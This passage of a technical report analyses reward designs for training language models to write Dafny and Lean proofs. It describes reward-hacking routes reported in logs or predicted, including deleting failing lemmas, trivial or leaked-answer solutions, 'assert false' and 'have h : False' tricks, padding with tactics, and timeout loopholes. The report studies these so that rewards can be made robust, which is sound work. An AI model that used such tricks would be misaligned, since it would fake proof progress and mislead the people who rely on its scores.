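Deleting a step removes both its deduction and its risk of failure from the plan's score. Suppose a step deducts 10 points, works half the time and leads to something worth 100. From that point on, the plan scores an average of 40 with the step (half of 100, minus 10) and 100 without it. If the plan has an 80% chance of getting that far, deleting the step raises its total score by 48.

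Manchuliantsau applied this to 26 plans with 57 removable steps. Removing a step raised the score in 27 cases, and every plan had at least one such step. A language model then revised each plan five times to raise its score. It could add, merge or remove steps, but it wasn't told that removing one might help. For 21 of the 26 plans, it found a higher-scoring version containing claims of progress that no remaining step accounted for, and only one plan improved with every change accounted for.

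Using a second model to judge the plans did not help. In all 26 pairs, it identified the original as the more complete plan but preferred the shortened one. It did help to withhold the score from any plan with a gap and list what was missing. The number of plans with a fully accounted-for improvement rose from one to 13, although versions with gaps still beat the original score for 17 plans.

The study covers one scoring formula and one set of plans, and it changed no model's weights. Dafny is also stricter than the plan scorer, because deleting a lemma that a proof needs causes at least one new error. In both cases, though, whoever writes the proof or plan decides how many steps it has, and every step included can lose points.

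Models may tend to delete failing proofs even without a reward that encourages it. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, supervised a Claude agent through about 500 hours of work in Lean and found that it tended to abandon a proof when it met many errors. No reward was involved, so the agent already had this habit. They added an instruction to every task to fix errors one by one, and credit it with the largest improvement in quality they saw. In a later Dafny run by Tan, with several turns per problem, 293 of the 558 training attempts that began with a failure collapsed into empty or nearly empty replacements, though Tan doesn't attribute this to the reward. An error count that favours shorter proofs would reinforce such habits.

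### Tan's first run: a fixed payment for building

A fixed reward for code that compiles avoids the need to count errors. Tan used one in the thesis's first Dafny experiment, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The problems came from a Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming tasks, with 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a description, a formal specification and an empty method or function to fill in.

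The model wrote eight programs for each training prompt. The reward script first built each program with verification switched off, and ran the verifier only if the build succeeded.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Builds and verifies | 1 |
| Builds but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Does not build, or fails the cheating check | 0 |

The cheating check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejected explicit ways of switching off the proof, such as `assume false`. Tan left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the model could change in whatever way earned the most reward.

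Validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while reward on the training problems had reached 0.752. Tan takes this as a sign of overfitting. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier.

How much of the 0.581 came from programs that only built? If a share v of the programs verified and a share b built without verifying, then

$$v + 0.1\,b = 0.581, \qquad v + b \le 1$$

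so v lies between 53.4% and 58.1%. The build payment contributed at most 0.047 of the reward at the peak. At the start it could have contributed everything, because a reward of 0.022 is also what a model would get if 22% of its programs built and none verified. The payment may therefore have mattered a great deal early on, when there was little else to learn from, but verified programs earned nearly all of the later reward.

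Many of those programs were not the intended solutions. Tan examined the outputs that the software logged at each checkpoint for five validation prompts and described three failure modes.

The first is trivial specifications, as in the task where returning 0 was enough, although the description asked for an algorithm to pack cowbells.

The second is leaked answers. In a task about a farm's remaining area, the file contained a helper function that computed `a * b - a - b + 1`, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model's entire solution was `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`. This program is correct, unlike the one that returns 0, but the model earned full reward for copying a name from the prompt and learned little about programming or proof.

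The third is the drift towards Dafny templates that build but do not verify. Tan calls this a weaker form of reward optimisation than the other two. It is the only one that depends on partial credit, since a pass-or-fail reward would also have given full credit to the trivial answer and the copied one.

Five prompts out of 265 are enough to show that a hack occurred, but not how common it was. The logged programs also became shorter and more repetitive during training, but a model that returns constants or calls leaked functions would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for the third failure mode in particular. The reward figures imply that, at the peak, at most 47% of validation programs built without verifying. In a later run on tasks filtered to remove weak and leaky specifications, validation reward never rose above 0.247, which is a further hint about the first two modes.

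The run is also hard to reconcile with the argument that safe partial answers trap a weak model. Too few of the untrained model's programs verified for real attempts to beat a safe 0.1, yet by the peak more than half verified. The flawed tasks may explain this. When the specification is trivial or leaks the answer, a short program that builds has a good chance of verifying too, so learning to write code that builds leads directly to the full reward. If so, the same 0.1 would be more likely to trap a model on sound tasks. Tan did not repeat the run without the build reward, so that reward's effect remains uncertain.

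### Shrinking the payment, or keeping failures below zero

One way to limit the reward for compiling is to reduce it as the model improves. *SLMFix* (2025) describes this for a small model that repairs programs in specialised languages. If q is the share of programs in the current batch that pass a syntax check, a program receives 1 − q for passing the check, plus q times a score between 0 and 1 for how well it does what the user asked. When 20% of programs pass, valid code that does the wrong thing still receives at least 0.8. When 90% pass, it is guaranteed only 0.1.

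This scheme would help less than it seems if it were applied to proofs, with the verifier's verdict as the second score. In a group where nothing verifies and only some programs compile, GRPO's normalisation restores the reward for compiling to full strength, however small that reward has become. The scheme suits *SLMFix* better because the second score in *SLMFix* is graded, so it can separate attempts that all pass the syntax check.

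Other designs give every failed attempt zero or less, so only a complete solution earns a positive reward. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) released a checker of this kind for C++ programs, which uses compilation and tests rather than proofs. A complete pass earns 1, or 0.975 if the answer has a minor formatting error. Incomplete attempts score between −1 and 0, depending on how many checks and tests they pass. Some tasks add their own checks, and a program must then pass both sets to earn a positive reward.

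The same paper describes a more generous reward for one exercise, writing a program that cleans up phone numbers. The reward is the average of twelve checks, each scored 1 or −1. A program that fails two of them is wrong but still earns 2/3.

Under GRPO, keeping the scores of failed attempts at or below zero only caps partial credit at half the full reward, a much higher cap than Tan's 0.1. Because GRPO normalises the scores, adding 1 to every score and then halving it changes nothing. On that scale, a failed attempt earns between 0 and 0.5 and a full pass earns 1.

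The sign does matter for simpler algorithms that use the reward without subtracting a baseline, because capping the score of failed attempts at zero ensures that training never reinforces them. It also matters when the model can decline to answer. If declining earns 0, it scores higher than any failed attempt with a negative score, so it should instead score lower than those attempts, like Ma and colleagues' −1.5.

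Crashes in the checking software raise the same problem. If the training script records a crash as 0, the crashed attempt ranks above every genuine failure. Mishra and colleagues instead give it the average score of the valid attempts in its group, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Their published results don't test the zero ceiling, because the training runs used their own reward settings, which may differ from those of the released checker.

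## Rewarding the share of proof obligations met

An error count depends partly on how much the model writes, so deleting a half-proved lemma can raise the reward. Ma and colleagues instead score a submission against a list of proof obligations fixed before the model starts. Their score, the obligation ratio, is the weighted share of those obligations that the submission proves.

They use it for two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its proof annotations and has to write them. In code generation, it receives the specification with a placeholder in place of the code, and has to write both the code and the proof.

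### How the ratio works

Every error that the verifier reports goes into one of five categories, each with a weight that depends on the task:

| Category | What the verifier must establish | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | What a method or lemma guarantees when it returns | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions | What must hold wherever one method calls another | 0.5 | 0.25 |
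| Safety | Array indexes in range, no division by zero and so on | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Invariants | Each loop invariant holds at the start and after every pass | 0.25 | 1 |
| Termination | Loops and recursion come to an end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The category depends on the kind of obligation named in the error message. If a postcondition fails because a loop invariant is too weak, the error counts as a failed postcondition.

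The calculation then has four steps:

1. Before the attempt, the training environment verifies the program that the task supplies and counts the obligations it leaves open in each category c. This number is $N_c$. (In annotation repair, the environment adds some extra obligations, the hidden probes described below.)
2. When the model submits a program, the environment runs the same check and counts the failures in each category, $e_c$.
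3. Each category gets a score of $r_c = \max(0, N_c - e_c)/N_c$.
4. The obligation ratio is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that have any obligations:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{W}\sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Here the sum covers only those categories, and W is their combined weight.

Take an invented repair task with two open postconditions, two safety conditions and four invariants. A submission fails one postcondition and one invariant. Its category scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.75, so

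$$\Omega = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 0.25 + 1} \approx 0.71$$

The list has no calls or termination conditions, so those two categories are left out. The maximum in step 3 keeps a category's score from going below zero, so a submission with nine failed invariants scores the same for invariants as one with four.

Returning the supplied program unchanged should earn 0, because its failures are exactly the ones that set $N_c$. The ratio therefore measures improvement over that program.

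According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier by default combines all the obligations in a method into a single query and reports only which method was responsible if that query times out. Ma and colleagues have the verifier check each obligation separately so that they can count individual failures.

### Why the total has to come from the task

Suppose the environment instead counted the obligations in whatever the model submitted. A program with a single, unproved postcondition would score 0 out of 1. The model could then add nine loop invariants, each just `true`. Dafny would prove these immediately, because `true` holds before the loop and after every pass, and the score would rise to 9 out of 10. Scoring each category of obligation separately would limit the gain but not remove it, since one `invariant true` would still earn full credit for invariants.

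With a fixed total, these invariants earn no credit themselves because they are not on the list of obligations. An invariant can raise the reward only by helping Dafny prove a listed obligation, which `true` cannot do.

*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing code, addresses a similar problem by giving a reward of 0 to vacuous clauses such as `ensures true`. Without this rule, a vacuous specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and the model might need many updates to rediscover useful specifications. This is a prediction about training, like the warning from Ma and colleagues about trivial invariants. The filter has to recognise every form of vacuous clause, including `x == x` and `0 <= 1`. A fixed list of proof obligations removes that need, but is only available when someone other than the model has written the specification.

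The list also has to be correct. In one code generation task about sorting, automatically removing the method bodies left a stray `return s;` outside any method. A model submitted five programs, and in most of them the only error Dafny reported was about one loop invariant. All five scored 0, probably because Dafny couldn't parse the supplied program, so there were no obligations to count.

### Code that does not compile

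Code that does not compile produces no failed obligations, so the formula would give it full marks. Ma and colleagues set its ratio to 0 instead.

Their published logs suggest that the rule didn't always work. In one repair task, the model twice added a `reveal` statement that Dafny rejected as invalid syntax, but both submissions received a ratio of 1. The environment had labelled the syntax error "unknown", the same label it gives to a failed assertion, which may be why the rule did not apply. A Python program that Nagini could not translate did get 0, as intended. A designer should test this rule with deliberately broken files before training, because a model can very easily learn to break the syntax.

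### Does deleting code still pay?

Deleting everything doesn't earn the model a reward. If the model returns to the placeholder, all the original obligations fail again and the ratio falls to 0. In one logged repair episode, a model submitted a nearly empty file, which Dafny accepted because it contained nothing to reject. The obligation ratio was 0.4, but the integrity audit's penalty for removing the specification took the total below zero.

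Deleting a failing helper is less clear. Recall the method `Add`, which inserts a number into a sorted sequence, and the lemma `InsertFacts`, which the model wrote to help prove it. Suppose the task has five postconditions on its list. One belongs to `Add`, and the other four, in other methods, already verify. The result depends on whether the environment counts failures inside a lemma that the model added:

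| Version | Ratio if the lemma's own failures count | Ratio if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| None of the lemma's three postconditions proved | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lemma and call deleted | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two of the three proved | 0.8 | 1 |
| Lemma fully proved | 1 | 1 |

The formula counts every failure that the verifier reports in a category, which matches the middle column. On that reading, deleting the unfinished lemma doubles the score, as it could with a plain error count. But Ma and colleagues also write that a submission's own annotations never count as obligations, which fits the right-hand column. On that reading, deleting the lemma lowers the score by 0.2, but the model gets full marks if it states any lemma that implies the postcondition and leaves it unproved, even if the lemma is false.

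A fixed total therefore stops a model from raising its score by adding easy obligations or emptying the file, but it doesn't determine how to treat failed helper lemmas. Both columns are predictions, since none of the logged episodes shows a model deleting a lemma to raise its ratio.

### What the weights prevent

The weights are meant to stop a model from earning reward on easy obligations while leaving the difficult one unproved. Ma and colleagues warn that with equal weights, a program with trivial invariants can score about as well as a real partial proof.

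An invented code generation task shows how this can happen. Its proof obligations are two postconditions, two safety conditions, two invariants and one termination condition.

| | Trivial program | Partial proof |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions met | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Safety conditions met | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariants met | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Termination met | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Ratio with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.63 |
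| Ratio with the code generation weights | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Under GRPO, the order of rewards matters far more than the gap between them. In a group with seven trivial programs and one partial proof, the partial proof gets an advantage of −2.65 with equal weights and +2.65 with the unequal weights.

In annotation repair the code is already correct, so a failed postcondition always comes from a missing or wrong invariant. Invariants therefore carry the most weight there.

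The weights make a trivial program less likely to outscore a partial proof, but it can still happen. The trivial program still gets a ratio of 0.50, and the partial proof in the table would drop to 0.44 if it also failed its termination condition. Ma and colleagues support the weights by comparing the scores of such programs, not by training models with different weights.

(The example includes invariants to match their warning. By their own counting rule, a placeholder contains no loops and so adds no loop invariants to the list, which means that the fixed total should already block much of this particular trick in code generation.)

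Weighting the categories also doesn't distinguish easy obligations from hard ones within the same category. The array search from the start of this report has three postconditions, and the single line `pos := arr.Length;` meets two of them. If these are the only obligations, this useless line scores 0.67. A correct loop without invariants can't score higher, because Dafny can't prove the third postcondition for it either. The model would need both the right algorithm and a suitable invariant to score higher. Giving the third postcondition a larger weight would help, but someone would have to decide which postcondition is the hard one for every task.

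### Failed annotations that hide failed postconditions

In a more serious case from the logs, a wrong program outscored a correct one. The task was to find two positions in an unsorted array whose numbers add up to a target. The model's first program moved inwards from both ends of the array, a method that works only if the array is sorted. Dafny rejected its loop invariants with four errors, but the obligation ratio was 1. Two submissions later, the model switched to a correct search that tries every pair, but it left out the invariants needed to prove it, and the program scored 0.67.

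The wrong program did so well because Dafny's verifier, according to its documentation, treats each invariant as a known fact inside the loop even if the proof of the invariant fails. The program's invariants almost repeated the postconditions, so the postconditions followed from them. All four errors were in the model's own invariants. The list made from the placeholder contained no loop invariants, so these errors apparently did not lower the reward.

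One of these invariants also required the left position to stay below the right one. The loop ends only when that is no longer true, so after the loop the invariant and the exit condition contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny accepted even the program's last line, `assert false`.

Assertions can have the same effect, because Dafny assumes an asserted statement in all the code after it. In a repair task about whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, the ratio went from 0.67 to 1 when the model asserted the fact its proof was missing. Dafny couldn't prove the assertion, but it could now prove the postcondition from it, and the score didn't count the failed assertion. The model later finished that proof. In another attempt at the same task, it reached 1 the same way on the second of its 18 submissions but never finished the proof.

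These look like ordinary mistakes, or reasonable steps in debugging a proof, rather than learned hacks. But they suggest a very easy hack, in which a model starts every method with `assert false`. Dafny would report one failed assertion and then accept every postcondition, and if the pattern in the logs holds, the ratio would be 1. The integrity audit would probably allow this, since it accepted the wrong search program, which contained the same statement. It did so because Dafny checks assertions, unlike assumptions.

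This is a prediction, and the training results give some evidence that it did not happen on a large scale. Ma and colleagues report that reward and the share of held-out programs that verified rose together in their runs. The trick also never earns more than a full proof, which gets a large bonus. It matters most on problems where no attempt in the group verifies.

One defence is to remove every annotation that fails and recheck the program, repeating this until all the remaining annotations hold, and only then count failed postconditions. The wrong search program would lose the failed invariants that its score depended on, and `assert false` would be removed before it could affect the count. This requires extra calls to the verifier. For a lemma, the environment would similarly keep the postconditions that Dafny has proved and drop the others, so a finished part of a lemma still counts if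 it helps with something on the list.

### Hidden probes

In annotation repair, checking only the specification misses most of the work. A proof may need five invariants to establish one postcondition, and a model that finds four may still fail that postcondition. To give credit for those four, Ma and colleagues use the annotations from a reference proof as probes hidden from the model. The environment records where each annotation stood, inserts it as a checked assertion at the same place in the submission, and tests whether the submission's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

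A logged episode from the task about a value that occurs exactly once shows the effect. The list appears to have had one postcondition and two probes, because the formula then gives exactly the logged ratios:

| Submission | Postcondition | Probes passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 1 of 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Failed | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Hidden by a failed assertion | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Proved | 2 of 2 | 1, plus the bonus |

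Between submissions 1 and 2, the model found the invariant it needed, which linked the counter to the returned answer. Without the probes, both submissions would have scored 0. The change from submission 2 to submission 3 is an example of the less welcome effect described above, though here it led the model to the last missing fact.

If a reference invariant is inserted as another invariant on the same loop, Dafny can use the probe in its own proof. Suppose a submission for the array search contains only the invariant that keeps `pos` in range, and the probe is the other one, that no earlier position holds `key`. The probe holds before the loop because there are no earlier positions. Dafny can then assume that it holds at the start of each pass, and because the code returns if the current element is `key`, it still holds at the end. The probe passes, and Dafny can now prove the third postcondition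 as well, although the submission contributed only the range of `pos`.

The probe is an assertion at the top of the loop, so it has to follow from what the submission has established. The range of `pos` doesn't imply anything about earlier elements, so the probe fails, as it should.

Ma and colleagues compared probes inserted as invariants with probes inserted as isolated assertions, using deliberately trivial submissions annotated only with vacuous invariants. These submissions passed more than half of the probes inserted as invariants, but the pass rate fell to roughly a third of that with isolated assertions. Isolation also keeps one failed probe from hiding another, since Dafny would otherwise assume the failed one while checking the next. With isolated assertions, the share of probes that real submissions passed rose during training, so the measure was tracking something the models were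 learning.

A false invariant in the submission can make a probe provable even when the probe is checked in isolation. If a loop has the invariant `false`, every assertion at the top of that loop follows from it. Removing failed annotations before checking the probes would also prevent this.

Dafny can already prove many reference annotations from the code and the specification. A model would earn reward for these without doing anything, so before training the environment tests every probe on the supplied program and discards those that pass. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs with specifications and proofs, this removes about two thirds of the extracted annotations. Some human authors evidently write more annotations than the current verifier needs.

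### Where probes fall short

Probes require a reference proof and a submission with the same code as the reference, so that there is somewhere to insert each probe. Ma and colleagues therefore don't use them in code generation, where the task supplies no reference and a model may choose a different algorithm.

Probes may also undervalue a valid proof that differs from the reference. For the array search, a model could write `key !in arr[..pos]`, which means that `key` is not among the first `pos` elements. This is logically equivalent to the reference invariant, but the solver doesn't always prove such equivalences without help. In the episode in the table above, Dafny needed an explicit assertion that the slice of an array up to its full length is the whole array. A probe can fail because a similar assertion is missing, even if the submission's invariant is as strong as the reference.

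A proof that verifies but differs from the reference still ranks above every failed attempt because of the bonus. But if all eight attempts in a group verify, and seven score 3 while one scores 2.67 because it missed some probes, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −2.65. Training then pushes the model away from a correct proof because it differs from the reference. This follows from the formula, but nobody has reported it. A simple fix would be to give every verified program the same score.

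The filtering leaves most DafnyBench repair tasks with no probes. The remaining probes are concentrated in tasks with harder proofs, where partial credit is most useful. Tasks without probes are scored only on the obligations in their specification, and the median DafnyBench specification has two postconditions. If those are the only obligations, the ratio can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and with a single postcondition it can only be 0 or 1, so failed attempts often tie, as they do under a pass-or-fail reward. The ratio can take many more values on SWE-Proof, a set of Nagini programs that model fixes to real Python projects, where the median specification has eight postconditions.

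## Rewarding correct steps in a Lean proof

A Lean theorem usually starts as a single goal, so the training environment has no list of obligations to count like the one a Dafny program's specification provides. But Lean checks each tactic, and Kim and Yun used the results to reward individual steps.

### What Lean reports about each tactic

A training script can read Lean's record of each tactic through a program called the REPL. The REPL's reports, documented on Lean's package site, list each tactic with its goals and position in the file, and each error with its position.

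A proof can stop halfway without any tactic failing. As Gerbscheid and Cha (2025) discuss in Lean's online chat, the "unsolved goals" error comes from a check at the end of the proof, not from the last tactic.

Some tactics have no error because Lean never ran them. In one of Gerbscheid and Cha's examples, the line `apply trivial` fails and Lean doesn't try the next line. The same can happen with `<;>`, which runs a second tactic on every goal that the first one leaves. In `trivial <;> done`, `trivial` leaves no goals, so `done` never runs. According to Lean's documentation, even a second tactic that refers to something nonexistent would cause no error there.

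Other tactics succeed but don't help, like the one that turned 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5. Kim and Yun give a longer example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to prove that any function f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b is either always 0 or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the goal involved an unknown function, which it can't handle. The 14 tactics before it were all valid but had brought the model no closer to a proof.

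### Kim and Yun's scoring rule

Kim and Yun give every tactic a score:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the whole proof | 1 |
| The proof fails, and the tactic comes before the first error | −0.05 |
| The proof fails, and the tactic is at or after the first error | −0.1 |

The last row shows their first-error propagation rule. In the olympiad attempt, the 14 valid tactics get −0.05 each, and `omega` gets −0.1. The model then moved on to the converse, the easier half of the problem, but every tactic there also gets −0.1, whether or not it is right.

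First-error propagation penalizes correct work that follows an error, but without it, tactics that Lean skipped would count as valid because they have no errors. Lean also sometimes continues after an error. The *Tactic Language* chapter of the Lean Language Reference explains that when the tactics in a `case` block fail, Lean closes the goal with `sorry` and continues. Lean recovers in much the same way when the proof inside a `have` fails. A model could therefore write `have h : False`, fail to prove it, and use `h` to close every later goal without another error, much like starting a Dafny method with `assert false`. This exploit is only a prediction. First-error propagation would block it by giving all those later tactics −0.1.

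To train on these scores, Kim and Yun start with the ordinary group-relative advantage, which is based on whether Lean accepts the whole proof. For the first token of each tactic, they add the tactic's score minus the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. The first token is usually the keyword, such as `intro`, `apply` or `have`, which largely determines what the tactic will do.

They sampled four attempts per problem. The advantages come to:

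| Token | No attempt verifies | One of four verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof, first token of a tactic | – | 2.48 |
| Accepted proof, other tokens | – | 1.73 |
| Failed proof, first token before the first error | −0.05 | −0.88 |
| Failed proof, first token from the first error onward | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| Failed proof, other tokens | 0 | −0.58 |

When every attempt fails, the model now gets a weak signal. Kim and Yun don't divide the step scores by their standard deviation, so small scores stay small. All the advantages in a group of failed attempts are zero or negative. Training discourages every tactic in the attempt, but the valid ones half as much.

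### What the step scores added

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They used 10,000 proofs drawn at random from 3.26 million. The models wrote Lean directly, without reasoning in English first, and each run took less than a day on four GPUs.

They tested on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. A model solves a problem if at least one of its 32 or 64 attempts verifies. For STP-Lean:

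| Training | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Step reward only | 56.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

On MiniF2F, outcome reward alone improved results by 1.2 percentage points, and combining it with step reward improved them by 2.5. Step reward alone made almost no difference. Kim and Yun suggest that this is because it lacks a global objective. Their explanation fits the scoring rule, since a model can make more of its tactics valid without finishing more proofs.

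These differences are small. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so adding step rewards to outcome rewards helped the model solve about three more. Kim and Yun report a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each result, or about one problem. On ProofNet, the model trained with both rewards solved two or three more problems than the untrained model when each had 32 attempts, and no more when each had 64.

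DeepSeek-Prover gained less on MiniF2F, going from 57.2% without training to 57.4% with outcome reward alone and 57.8% with either step reward alone or both rewards together. With 64 attempts on ProofNet, both rewards together reached 18.5%, compared with 17.6% for outcome reward alone. So step rewards seem to help a little when combined with outcome rewards, but the evidence comes from two small models and a handful of problems.

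### Which parts of the design mattered

Kim and Yun also changed one part of the design at a time, using STP-Lean. These results are for 64 attempts:

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| No first-error propagation | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Same score of −0.1 for valid and failed tactics | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| Score of −0.5 from the first error onward | 59.2% | 18.6% |
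| No subtraction of the group's success rate | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Step credit on every token of the tactic | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Step credit on the last token | 57.5% | 17.7% |
| Step credit on the first token and the most uncertain tokens | 57.1% | 18.5% |

In the version in the third row, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so the reward does not depend on Lean's verdicts on individual tactics. The model still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, about one problem short of the full design. With 32 attempts, it scored slightly higher than the full design, 57.7% against 57.1%. At least on MiniF2F, then, most of the gain over outcome reward alone did not depend on telling valid steps from invalid ones.

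Where the credit was placed seems to have mattered more. When Kim and Yun spread the step credit over all of a tactic's tokens, the model scored 57.8% on MiniF2F, no better than with outcome reward alone. One plausible explanation is that extra weight on the keywords helps the model learn which kind of tactic to choose, even when that weight only reflects whether the whole proof passed.

The ProofNet results give more support for using Lean's verdicts on each step, since replacing them with equal scores for every step lowered the result by 0.9 percentage points. But that difference amounts to fewer than two of ProofNet's 186 problems, and no trained version beat the untrained model's 19.1%.

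Kim and Yun also tried the more common approach of crediting each tactic with later rewards as well as its own. They report that training became less stable, and the model solved 57.5% of MiniF2F.

### Paying for valid steps, or charging for them

Kim and Yun give negative scores to valid steps in a failed proof. If the score were +0.05 instead, a model could collect reward by writing `skip`, which does nothing, or by introducing trivial facts with `have`. If training added up the scores, twenty such tactics would earn as much as a complete proof. Even if it didn't, each one would get a positive advantage in a group where every attempt failed, so training would make the model more likely to write another tactic where it could have stopped.

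Nobody has reported models gaming step rewards during training in Lean, but researchers have observed it in mathematics written in ordinary language, where a second model scores each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that these rewards led to nonsensical text and unnecessary steps, and reduced the problem by clipping the rewards and keeping the training objective bounded. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), reward rose quickly under two kinds of step reward while the answers became repetitive and less accurate.

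Lean checks steps more reliably than a second model does, but a model could still pad its proof with trivial facts, because each one is a valid step that even a completely accurate checker would reward.

Some padding is easy to detect. *The unused tactic linter* for Lean compares the goals before and after each tactic and warns if nothing changed. A reward script could give those tactics no credit. Lean has a similar warning for tactics that never run. Neither warning catches a trivial `have`, because it adds a new fact, which changes the proof state. Both would also miss the nine substitutions in the olympiad attempt.

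With negative scores, a model gains nothing by padding a failed proof. But Kim and Yun's rule gives every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1. If one attempt in four verifies, the first token of each tactic gets 2.48, while the token that ends the proof gets 1.73. The formula therefore predicts that an accepted proof with useless tactics will still teach the model to write them. Even before training, the model ended one proof with nine repetitions of `<;> assumption` after a tactic that should have left nothing to prove.

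Pass-or-fail rewards don't discourage redundant steps either. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that Lean warned about such steps in some proofs, but they ignored the warnings and gave full reward to any proof that passed.

Penalizing steps could cause the opposite problem. In a failed proof, each tactic adds another penalized token, so a model might learn to pack several steps into one large tactic, or to try a powerful tactic such as `nlinarith` immediately instead of preparing for it. Subtracting the group's success rate makes the penalty much larger on easier problems. If half the attempts verify, each valid tactic in a failed proof gets an extra −0.55 instead of −0.05.

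This is also a prediction for Lean, but *Stop Summation* (2025) observed something very similar in ordinary-language mathematics. Subtracting a baseline at every step penalized longer answers more heavily, and the model ended up writing its answers as a single step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists both adding needless steps and writing hardly any as known ways of exploiting step rewards.

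In Kim and Yun's experiments, the average length of the proofs stayed stable under every kind of reward they tried, which is good evidence against large-scale padding. It is weaker evidence against larger tactics, because they measured length in tokens, and a model could write fewer but longer tactics without changing the total. Their examples, which they call anecdotal, suggest if anything that the trained model took smaller steps. On a 1960 olympiad problem, the untrained model called `nlinarith` too early and failed, while the trained model first proved some intermediate facts and succeeded.

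Penalizing each step is safer when the model can't avoid the penalty by stopping early. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs one tactic at a time. It receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, to encourage short proofs. An attempt ends only when AlphaProof finds a proof or runs out of time, so it can't reduce the penalty by giving up. Kim and Yun's models, by contrast, write a whole proof at once and can end it at any point.

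Kim and Yun's treatment of slow proofs also creates a loophole. If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check an attempt, they record a failure but set its tactic scores to 0, which is higher than −0.05. When no attempt in the group verifies, a proof too slow to check therefore gets a higher advantage than one that Lean checks and rejects. A model could exploit this by adding a very slow tactic to proofs it expects to fail. No one has reported a model doing so, and scoring timeouts like errors would close the loophole.

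### Scoring what each tactic does to the goals

Kim and Yun's rule gives a valid tactic the same score whether it solves half the problem or does nothing. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a tactic contributes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, and they tested three additions to the reward for success.

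The first is the number of tactics in the proof:

$$R_{\text{count}} = \mathrm{Count}(p)$$

The second is the average degree of automation. Each tactic has a fixed rating $v_i$, and tactics that do a lot of work at once, such as `ring` for algebra or `linarith` for linear arithmetic, rate highly. For a proof with n tactics,

$$R_{\text{automation}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The third compares the number of open goals before and after a tactic:

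$$R_{\text{goals}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_i^{\text{after}}}{g_i^{\text{before}}}\right)$$

A tactic scores 1 if it closes the only open goal, 0.5 if it closes one of two open goals, and 0 if the number of open goals stays the same or increases.

Ji and colleagues added these terms only to the rewards for proofs that Lean accepted. Every failed proof got the same fixed reward, however close it came, so the terms were a bonus for style rather than partial credit. They couldn't distinguish between attempts in a group where every attempt failed. Ji and colleagues also chose training problems that the model solved in between one eighth and one half of its attempts, and they sampled 24 attempts per problem. Even at a success rate of one eighth, all 24 would fail only about 4% of the time.

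They tested each addition separately, with a weight of 1, on MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With tactic count | 69.2% |
| With automation | 68.0% |
| With change in goals | 67.2% |

Compared with the success-only reward, the model solved two more of the 244 problems with the tactic-count term, one fewer with the automation term and three fewer with the goal-change term. Ji and colleagues concluded that the simple reward was enough. Differences this small don't show that any of the terms is harmful, but they give no good reason to use them. The experiment didn't reward steps in failed proofs, so it provides little evidence about doing so.

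The one gain is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their printed formula gives a higher reward for more tactics. With a weight of 1, the tactic count would far outweigh the reward for success. Suppose that four of eight attempts fail and score 0, three succeed with 20 tactics each, and one succeeds with five. If success itself is worth 1, the long proofs each score 21 and the short one scores 6. The mean is 8.6, so the short proof gets a negative advantage (−0.27), and training discourages a correct and concise proof. The code may have scaled the count or reversed its sign.

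### How to farm a goal count

A more basic weakness of the formula for the change in goals is that a tactic that opens new goals never scores below 0. A model can therefore split a goal without penalty and then earn credit for closing the easy part.

Suppose the task is to prove that some statement P(n) holds for every natural number n. The model can split off the case n = 0, which usually needs only a calculation, and then do the same for n = 1:

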